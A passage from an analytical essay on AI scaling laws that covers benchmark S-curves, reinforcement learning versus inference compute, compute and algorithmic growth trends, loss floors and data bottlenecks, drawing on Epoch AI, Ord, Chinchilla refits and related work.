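A plateau well below 100% needs a different explanation. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But a user needs one answer, and among the common automatic selection methods the researchers tried, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model was producing correct answers that these methods failed to select. The test didn't cause the 65% plateau that Khatri and colleagues found either, since they reached different plateaus on the same problems by changing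 the training method.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, uses these S-curves to defend Altman's claim. It estimates that scores on most tests rise from below 10% to above 90% over roughly half to two orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Because the curves are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but lopsided on an ordinary one, the post argues that the logarithm is the natural measure of intelligence. By analogy with the curves for questions on human IQ tests, it estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds something like 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take about 18 orders of magnitude.

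A commenter objected that the curves have this shape by design, because nobody releases a test that models have already mastered, test makers make tests hard enough that scores don't reach the top too soon, and any fixed test leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. The commenter expected the curves to look much the same however fast AI was improving. The post's author replied that the regularity appears only on the logarithmic scale.

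The objection seems right about the plateaus, and the four-problem example also supports it on the slope. If many kinds of tests took similar multiples of compute to master, that would be some evidence for the logarithmic scale. But the post gets its multiples by assuming that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and relabelling an axis of dates as compute, so they aren't independent measurements of performance against compute.

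### A forecast of coding scores

In *Scaling AI* (2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn forecast performance near the top of an S-curve. He started from a power law that OpenAI had published with GPT-4, which related training compute to success on 23 programming problems from the HumanEval test. To put the law in familiar terms, he assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and converted OpenAI's measure of performance back into a pass rate.

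A $10 million model would then pass about 64% of the time, a $100 million model about 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. The first tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, and the next ten-thousandfold increase adds 17.

Lohn called these sharply diminishing returns. He was right, but part of the decline comes from the percentage scale he used, since a model at 74% can gain at most 26 points. He also noted that a system that used GPT-4 in a cleverer way already held the record on the full test, at 94.4%. Reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

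Developers now report their results on harder tests. In June 2026, Microsoft AI reported that its mid-sized model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition programming problems, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software tasks that still leaves plenty of room for improvement. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME exam, whereas o1 had averaged 74% on the 2024 exam with one attempt per problem. The next model can gain at most three points on the 2025 exam, so a chart of AIME scores will look flat from now on, however much models improve.

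These results did not require a trillion dollars. Microsoft's model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Lohn's estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. His forecast described what more spending would achieve with the methods behind GPT-4, and those methods have since changed. He had expected something like this, writing that the gains at the time were coming from inventive use of existing models rather than from scale.

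### Two straight lines with different slopes

The two panels of the o1 chart share a vertical axis, so Ord could compare the two kinds of compute in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He judged that each panel covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord concluded that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

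In general, if one line is r times as steep as the other, multiplying the first kind of compute by F has the same effect as multiplying the second by F^r. With r = 2, a factor of 100 becomes 10,000. Because r is an exponent, small errors in the slope have large effects. Ord's readings of 60 points and 33 points, taken literally, give an r of about 1.8, which makes the factor about 4,300 instead of 10,000. If r were 1.5, the factor would be 1,000.

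Ord checked the estimate against other OpenAI results. A chart from o3's launch showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude, which fits his slope well. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as he would expect if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two tests. This check is weaker because OpenAI hadn't published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so Ord could say only that a further tenfold increase would fit.

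A few weeks earlier, Ord had compared the two sources of improvement differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He attributed the improvement at the same number of tokens to the training itself, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning. On hard maths problems, 6 points came from the training and 28 from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain there, and for 63% and 92% on two other tests. But the two contributions aren't independent, because reinforcement learning had also taught the model to make good use of those longer chains.

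Shallow slopes didn't matter much at first, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might raise the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concluded that cheap scaling of this kind was nearly over, so the wall he had in mind is again an unaffordable cost.

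In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research group Epoch AI agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. But it is cautious about Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read his slopes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The slope also depends on the training method. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gave a line more than twice as steep as a common earlier method did, though at far smaller scales than o1 and o3. If OpenAI's methods improved by that much while inference stayed the same, r would fall from 2 to 1 and Ord's 10,000 would become 100.

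Epoch AI also pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. This shifts the curve to the left without changing its slope, so the next gain still multiplies the cost by the same factor, but from a lower starting point.

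Later results address only part of the dispute. The curves that Meta and Microsoft AI published in 2026 suggest that roughly logarithmic gains from reinforcement learning can continue through long runs, which in Microsoft's case lasted thousands of steps. The curves cover only training, so they don't show how its slope compares with the slope for inference. In addition, Meta's horizontal axis shows training steps, which are proportional to compute only if each step uses the same amount of compute.

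*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the ratio as constant. Most of its reinforcement-learning runs covered only the early part of the S-curve, so the researchers fitted straight lines against log compute. The lines were steeper for models that had pretrained on more tokens. A slope read from o1 in 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to reinforcement learning on a model with a different pretraining history.

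## Why exponentially growing inputs give steady progress

A scaling law relates performance to compute, but most people follow AI by comparing this year's models with last year's. The improvement from year to year depends on both the shape of the scaling curve and how quickly developers increase compute.

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it is C₀·g^t. Under logarithmic returns, performance is then

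P(t) = P(0) + b·log₁₀(g)·t

where b is still the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Nothing in front of t changes over time, so performance rises by the same amount every year.

Under a power law, the excess loss after t years is

A·C₀^(−α)·g^(−αt)

Each year multiplies the excess loss by g^(−α), so the percentage cut stays the same while the absolute cuts shrink.

Here are both laws with compute growing fourfold a year. The logarithmic law adds 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The power law has α = 0.05, no floor, and a starting loss of 1.

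| Year | Compute (units) | Points gained this year | Points per added unit | Excess loss | Cut in excess loss this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 4 | 3.01 | 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.01 | 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.01 | 0.063 | 0.812 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.01 | 0.016 | 0.758 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.01 | 0.0039 | 0.707 | 0.051 |

Under the logarithmic law, a unit of compute added in the fifth year yields 1/256 as much improvement as one added in the first, but the total gain is three points in each of those years. Under the power law, the excess loss falls by 6.7% a year, so it halves every ten years.

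Better algorithms speed up progress. If they triple what each unit of compute achieves every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. The logarithmic law then gives 5.4 points a year, and the power law cuts the excess loss by 11.7% a year. Tripling the growth factor less than doubles yearly progress, because progress depends on the logarithm of that factor.

Under logarithmic returns, accelerating progress requires extremely large increases in compute. To gain 3 points in the first year, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and 24 in the fourth, a developer would have to multiply compute by 4, then 16, then 256, then 65,536.

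### The derivation of a "soft wall"

Some people draw a gloomier conclusion from the power law and exponentially growing compute: that pretraining is running into a "soft wall". The argument starts by writing the growth of compute as dC/dt = kC, where k is the natural logarithm of g. The rate at which the loss changes over time is its slope with respect to compute, multiplied by the rate at which compute grows:

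dL/dt = −αA·C^(−α−1) × kC = −αkA·C^(−α)

Exponential growth in C offsets most of the diminishing returns. The gain per added unit is proportional to 1/C^(1+α), but the number of units added each year is proportional to C, so the yearly improvement is proportional to C^(−α). Because C grows exponentially, the yearly improvement still shrinks exponentially.

The second step adds up all the improvement still to come. Integrating over unlimited time gives a total of

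A·C₀^(−α)

The total improvement still available equals the excess loss at the start. It is easy to drop the exponent and write this total as A·C₀, but that would wrongly imply that a developer who started with more compute had more improvement ahead of it. The second step therefore proves only that the loss can't fall below the floor, which the formula already implied before time was added as a variable.

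When compute grows exponentially, the yearly cut in loss does shrink exponentially, but the word makes the slowdown sound more drastic than it is. With α = 0.05, the yearly cut takes ten years to halve if compute grows fourfold a year, and 5.6 years if effective compute grows twelvefold. With Pearce and Song's exponent of 0.178, it halves much faster, in 2.8 and 1.6 years respectively. The two exponents can fit past results almost equally well, so those results leave a lot of doubt about how quickly the gains will shrink.

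Faster growth in compute makes this slowdown worse. A developer that scales faster has a lower loss at every date, so it has less excess loss left to remove.

Whether this is a slowdown depends on how we measure progress. Progress is slowing if equal cuts in loss count as equal progress, but it is steady if we count halvings of the excess loss. The number of halvings since the start follows a logarithmic law, α·log₂(C/C₀), so with fourfold growth it rises by one every ten years indefinitely.

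The soft wall therefore means that absolute yearly gains shrink gradually and the loss never falls below its floor. The scaling law holds throughout, and the derivation assumes that compute keeps growing exponentially forever.

### Linear progress that people mistake for a plateau

If performance grows with the logarithm of resources, and resources grow exponentially, then performance improves linearly over time. People who expected exponential progress repeatedly see that it hasn't arrived and conclude that a plateau has begun. They can go on making that mistake for years while models improve at a constant rate.

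Two things make steady progress look more like a slowdown. First, a constant gain is a shrinking share of the total. Going from 10 points to 13 is a 30% improvement, while going from 40 to 43 is 7.5%. Second, companies now release models more often, so each release improves less on the one before, even if the yearly rate hasn't changed. At three points a year, a release every two years brings a gain of six points, while a release every three months brings less than one. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes such a faster schedule, with four models in the Gemini 4 series alone.

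This argument describes diminishing returns better than the word "plateau" does, but it is qualitative. It assumes logarithmic returns, and not every measure behaves that way. METR's time horizons, for example, have grown roughly exponentially. The argument also implies that progress will stay linear only as long as resources keep growing exponentially.

### When the inputs slow down

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years, then only 1.4-fold a year. Under the logarithmic law in the table above, the yearly gain drops from 3.01 points to 0.73. Under the power law, the yearly cut in excess loss drops from 6.7% to 1.7%. Under either law, an improvement that used to take two and a half years would take about ten.

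In the first five years, compute rose from 1 unit to 1,024 and the score rose by 15 points. In the next five, compute rose to about 5,500 units and the score rose by less than 4 points. The developer added more than four times as much compute in the second period as in the first, but the score gained only about a quarter as much. To an outsider this would look like a wall, especially if they read that the company had spent more than ever.

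Yet the relationship between compute and score has not changed. The scores from all ten years lie on one straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, but the line bends sharply at year five when they are plotted against date. A change in the relationship would bend both lines. Outsiders usually know when a model came out but not how much compute went into it, so they often have only the chart by date and can't tell from it whether inputs slowed or the relationship changed.

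Better algorithms would reduce the slowdown. If they still tripled the value of compute each year, annual growth in effective compute would fall from twelvefold to 4.2-fold, and yearly progress would drop by 42% instead of 76%. But algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, since researchers need compute to test new ideas.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than the fourfold growth in these examples. At that rate the logarithmic law gives 3.5 points a year, and the power law with α = 0.05 cuts the excess loss by 7.7% a year.

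Spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, the relevant scale here. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute.

Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030, but its research identifies several ways growth could slow. One involves training runs, which Epoch AI found have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Developers have economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and those at the frontier are on course to reach that limit around 2027. They could respond by using more chips at once.

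Another concerns the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's total stock of AI compute because others still hold much of it. Epoch AI argues that as their share rises, their growth will depend more closely on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Speeding up that growth would be hard because the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

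Finally, spending itself could stop growing. A fixed budget would then buy more compute only as fast as chips got cheaper.

This is how each case would affect yearly progress, if the scaling law and everything else stayed the same:

| What happens | Yearly growth in training compute | Points gained per year | Yearly cut in excess loss (α = 0.05) | Time to match one year of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
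| Current trend continues | 5 times | 3.5 | 7.7% | 1 year |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 2.8 | 6.2% | 1.3 years |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 2.0 | 4.5% | 1.8 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49 times | 0.9 | 2.0% | 4 years |

People might not notice the first slowdown. The last would probably convince many of them that scaling had failed, though progress would have slowed because further increases in compute were unaffordable, not because the effect of compute had changed.

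### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the reduction in compute needed for the same performance, at two- to sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold. Under the power law with α = 0.05, the excess loss would then fall by 10.9% to 15.6% a year.

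Even that range may be too narrow. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measures how much capability improves each year on a fixed compute budget. Its estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

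There may also be no single rate of algorithmic progress to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. Its experiments suggest that the gain could be only about twentyfold for small models trained with around 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times more efficient over the same decade, so hardware would have improved faster than algorithms did for those models.

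The large gains appear only at large scale, and they come from very few changes. At 2023 compute levels, the paper attributes 72% of the gain, measured logarithmically, to the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Most of the rest came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data.

This complicates the idea of effective compute, which treats better algorithms as a constant multiplier. If switching to transformers saves proportionally more compute in larger models, then the switch made the curve steeper instead of only shifting it. Ord's account, in which better algorithms lower A but leave α unchanged, would not fit that case. A smooth twelvefold growth rate also looks doubtful as a forecast, because an average over a decade that included the invention of the transformer is a poor guide to a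 decade without a comparable invention.

### Lu's argument for repeated efficiency doublings

If growth in spending must end at some point, continued scaling will have to come from efficiency gains. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) builds on this premise and proposes treating the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work a standard version of the model would require, regardless of how the developer carries it out. The energy needed is then the logical compute divided by an efficiency term, which covers chips, number formats, network design and software. Low-precision arithmetic, for instance, leaves the scaling law unchanged but reduces the energy needed to move along the curve.

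Lu then supposes that a developer has the same physical resources every year, that efficiency doubles d times a year, and that compute accumulates from one year to the next. The share of the original excess loss left after t years is

(1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d·ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the exponent of the scaling law, which Lu sets at 0.063 as an illustration. With no efficiency gains, the bracket becomes 1 + t, so compute grows only in a straight line. Lu's formula gives these results:

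| Efficiency doublings per year | Excess loss removed after 10 years | Excess loss removed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 (one every two years, as in Moore's law) | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| 0.75 (one every 16 months) | 30.8% | 50.2% |

Without doublings, the second decade removes less than four percentage points. With a doubling every two years, it removes about 15, not far below the 25 removed in the first decade. The scaling law has the same exponent in each row.

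The 16-month figure comes from an estimate of how quickly algorithms improved at a fixed image-recognition task between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024, or about four doublings a year, but notes that the two figures aren't comparable. The second figure also covers the cost of using a model at a level developers had already reached, so it may not apply to the cost of training a better one.

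Lu's claim that repeated doublings are "required" holds in the long run, if "continued scaling" means steady yearly progress. Slower progress would need far fewer doublings. Over the past few years, training compute has grown mainly because developers raised their spending 3.5-fold a year. Lu allows for larger clusters and power budgets as a partial substitute for doublings, but they can only be a temporary one. At 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one that costs $525 billion.

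### Moore's law and the cost of a steady trend

The semiconductor industry has a longer record of steady progress that depended on growing inputs. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades. Plotted against time, this growth shows no sign of diminishing returns.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that the industry needed a steeply rising amount of research effort to keep growth steady. Each researcher contributed less and less to the growth rate, so the industry employed more of them. The doublings looked effortless because the chart left out this rising research effort.

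In a simple version of the model Tadepalli uses for AI research, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R/A^β, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology (not the constant in the scaling law), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, growth slows as A rises, so R must rise in proportion to A^β to keep the growth rate steady. If β were 0.2, for example, research effort would have to grow sixteenfold for technology to double every two years for 40 years.

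Another way to take time out of Moore's law is to plot the cost of a transistor against the total number ever made. In many industries, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. This is a power law with diminishing returns, so cost falls exponentially over time only if production grows exponentially. Similarly, excess loss falls by a fixed percentage a year only if compute grows exponentially.

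The parallel with AI isn't exact. The chip industry's output grew exponentially, whereas logarithmic returns would turn exponential growth in compute into linear growth in performance. The inputs also differ, because Bloom and colleagues studied research effort, which improves algorithms and chips, while a scaling law concerns the compute that goes into a model. AI companies face diminishing returns on both. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

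Unlike chips, AI can do some of the research needed to improve it. Tadepalli asks whether this could accelerate progress even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. That requires two returns to exceed one. The first is the number of times AI research output per unit of compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is a similar measure of how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do. The central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, but the first has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. In the rest, each round of improvement eventually contributed less than the next round required, so growth would slow without more outside inputs.

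### Steady and accelerating progress

In October 2026, Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Logarithmic returns would produce a steady pace of progress if effective compute grew by a constant factor each year. But the pace could also stay steady if inputs grew faster and faster while returns weakened, much as in the chip industry. Without figures for the inputs, outsiders can't tell which happened.

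A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview reported by The News International, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if research keeps getting harder, because AI could then be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that total computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. In that case, a project limited by human effort progresses faster in calendar time even as returns to compute diminish. But the safety report's finding is equally compatible with AI assistance that makes little difference, and Kavukcuoglu has an interest in presenting that assistance as important.

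Other evidence points to acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, but with substantial uncertainty about that share. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

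Progress on Epoch AI's capability index also sped up around April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It reports that since the first reasoning models appeared that September, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Faster growth in training compute doesn't readily explain this, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. In the logarithmic formula, the yearly gain is b·log₁₀(g), so if g stayed the same, b must have risen or some other input must have grown. Reasoning models changed both the training method and the compute used for each answer, and training compute totals don't include the compute used for answers.

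## Ceilings that a scaling law already contains

A scaling law can hold exactly and still imply a limit on results, however fast compute grows. The usual law contains two such limits. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A bottleneck is a higher minimum loss that applies when one of those inputs stops growing. Because the law implies both limits, a developer who ran into either would have no reason to think the law had failed.

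### What the floor stands for

To justify their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues started with an ideal predictor that assigns every possible next token its true probability. Even this predictor has some loss, because the same opening can continue in many ways. They call that loss the "entropy of natural text". A real model has a higher loss because its limited number of parameters only lets it approximate the ideal predictor, and because it was trained on a limited amount of text. Both added losses shrink as parameters and data grow, which leaves the ideal predictor's loss as the floor.

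"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates the floor at 1.69 nats per token, the loss of a predictor that always chooses among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69 ≈ 5.4). This is an average. The second half of a familiar name is nearly certain, while the first word of a new chapter is much harder to predict.

A fitted floor may also include loss from patterns in language that transformers can't learn at any size. This loss wouldn't shrink as models grow, so the fit would add it to the constant. Measurements of loss can't separate it from the loss caused by text that is truly unpredictable. A different kind of network might learn the missed patterns, but no network can predict what is truly unpredictable.

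An independent measurement of the entropy of text would settle how large each part is, but nobody has a reliable one. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates converge extremely slowly, so their limiting behaviour remains unresolved. The answer also depends on how much preceding text the predictor is given, because the next token becomes less uncertain as the context grows (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026).

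The floor also depends on the kind of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 0.667 on web pages, measured in a unit that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. A floor therefore applies to a particular mixture of text and family of models, not to language in general.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Nobody has trained a model down to the floor, so every estimate comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve and got a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, about four standard errors above the original 1.69. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which also made the published margins of error for the best compute split too narrow. They estimate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

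The two floors differ by about 7%, which is a lot compared with the loss above them. With the original constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is 0.25 above the floor. With the refitted constants, it predicts 1.97, which is only 0.16 above the floor. The correction removed more than a third of the improvement that still seemed possible. The advice on splitting compute between parameters and data is much more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds up under various changes to the analysis.

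Even the standard error of 0.03 is valid only if the formula is right. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the exponent and the size of the excess loss, so different combinations of the three can fit the same runs about equally well.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Meta's for Llama 3. They looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

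Mlodozeniec and Frei also give an example in which a fit produces a floor that doesn't exist. They generated ten artificial results, with 2% random noise, from a curve that has no floor but becomes less steep partway along. The usual formula can fit that flattening only by adding a floor. At 300 times the largest compute in those results, the true curve gives a loss of about 0.05, while every fit within 1% of the best one predicts between 0.12 and 0.24. They designed this case to be ambiguous, so it isn't evidence that Chinchilla's floor is an illusion.

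Later estimates haven't settled the question. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated floors between 1.89 and 1.96 for three ways of training on web text, but their data differed from Chinchilla's. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte on its own test text. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so if the extrapolation is right, only 7% of that loss can still be removed. The paper also repeats its calculations with the floor set at Kimi-K2-Base's loss, which would mean that none of it can be removed.

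The only firm constraint on a floor is that it can't be higher than the lowest loss a model has already reached on the same text. Any estimate of how far below that loss it lies is an extrapolation.

### Holding the data fixed

The bottleneck comes from the way the formula treats its two inputs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and α now describe the effect of parameters alone, and B and β describe the effect of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

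For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, which brings the loss to 1.94. If the number of parameters grows without limit with the same data, the parameter term shrinks to zero but the data term stays at 0.16, so the loss approaches 1.85 and never reaches the irreducible loss of 1.69.

The table compares larger models trained on the same data with larger models whose data grows in proportion.

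| Parameters | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.036 | 2.184 |
| 70 billion | 1.937 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.891 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 1.871 | 1.752 |
| 70 trillion | 1.861 | 1.722 |
| Unlimited | 1.853 | 1.690 |

With the data fixed, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 0.1 and the last by about 0.01. A model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens has a lower loss than a model of any size could reach on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 7 trillion parameters trained on the smaller dataset needs the same compute and has a loss of 1.871. The formula implies only that compute can't replace data, but a developer who could get no more data might conclude that compute had stopped working.

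The exact figures depend on the constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, Chinchilla's loss is 1.92 and the limit is 1.84. With the refit, they are 1.97 and 1.89. In all three versions, unlimited parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.08 to 0.09.

Economists' original law of diminishing returns describes the same situation. On a farm with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and the land limits how much the farm can produce. When land and labour grow together, economists speak of returns to scale instead. Kaplan and colleagues use "diminishing returns" in a sense close to its original one, for enlarging the model or the dataset alone.

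Model size also limits how far the loss can fall. With unlimited data, a 70-billion-parameter model would approach a loss of 1.77 under the published constants. Zhao and Ren show a similar pattern in the Pythia models. The small ones level off as training tokens accumulate, but the largest, with 12 billion parameters, keeps improving.

Other formulas give different numbers but have the same bottleneck. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that lets the effects of model size and data interact. On one set of runs, its errors in predicting larger models were about a third of those of Chinchilla's formula. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a stricter version in which the scarcer input alone determines the excess loss. Once data is the scarcer input, extra parameters have almost no effect, whereas in Chinchilla's formula they always help a little.

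### Training when data is scarce

Developers may soon face this bottleneck. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. Hoffmann and colleagues advise increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, so fourfold growth in compute calls for twice as much data every year. At 3% a year, the amount of text on the web takes about 23 years to double.

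A developer short of new text can train on the old text again. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the number of unique tokens, which then stays fixed, from the number of tokens processed, which grows with each pass. Chinchilla's formula doesn't distinguish them, so it implies that a second pass over the same text helps as much as training on new text.

Repeating training data helps for a while and then does harm. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and used far more compute than such a small dataset would normally justify. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data made the loss on unseen text rise. Even after the team tuned the number of passes for each model, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

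*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repeated data to Chinchilla's formula. The penalty grows with repetition and is higher for larger models and smaller datasets. After some number of passes over the data, a developer does better to use the remaining compute on a larger model.

Kim and colleagues then changed the training method and lowered the limit twice without adding any text.

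- **Stronger regularisation.** They increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models now did steadily better, and the fitted curve approached 3.43 as parameters grew.
- **Ensembles.** They trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions. With unlimited models of unlimited size, the estimated limit fell to 3.17. To match that, the usual method would need about five times as much data.

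The last two limits are extrapolations, but the team also trained a model that beat one of them. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, lower than the 3.43 they had estimated for unlimited parameters with stronger regularisation.

A data bottleneck is therefore a limit for one training method on one dataset, and a better method can get more from the same data. These experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's data. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the gains would persist with more data, but the curves are noisy, and the gains may not hold at trillions of tokens.

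### When the floor puts a task out of reach

People who invoke the floor usually care about what models can do, and loss matters to them only as a guide to that. Within a family of models, accuracy on a task often follows an S-curve as the loss falls. A simple formula for this is

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50%, and k determines how sharply accuracy rises as loss falls. If L₀ is far below the floor, no amount of compute can lower the loss enough for accuracy on that task to rise much, even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

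If k is 20 and L₀ is 1.70, a floor of 1.82 limits accuracy to about 8%, while a floor of 1.69 allows up to 55%. Both floors are estimates from Chinchilla's runs, so whether such a task looks nearly impossible or achievable depends on which estimate is used.

One researcher who has fitted curves of this kind reports that L₀ was far above the floor for every task they had worked with. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can locate L₀ only once some models' accuracy has begun to rise. On a task with L₀ far below the floor, that would never happen. Scores would stay near zero, and nobody could tell whether the task needed a slightly better model or was permanently out of reach.

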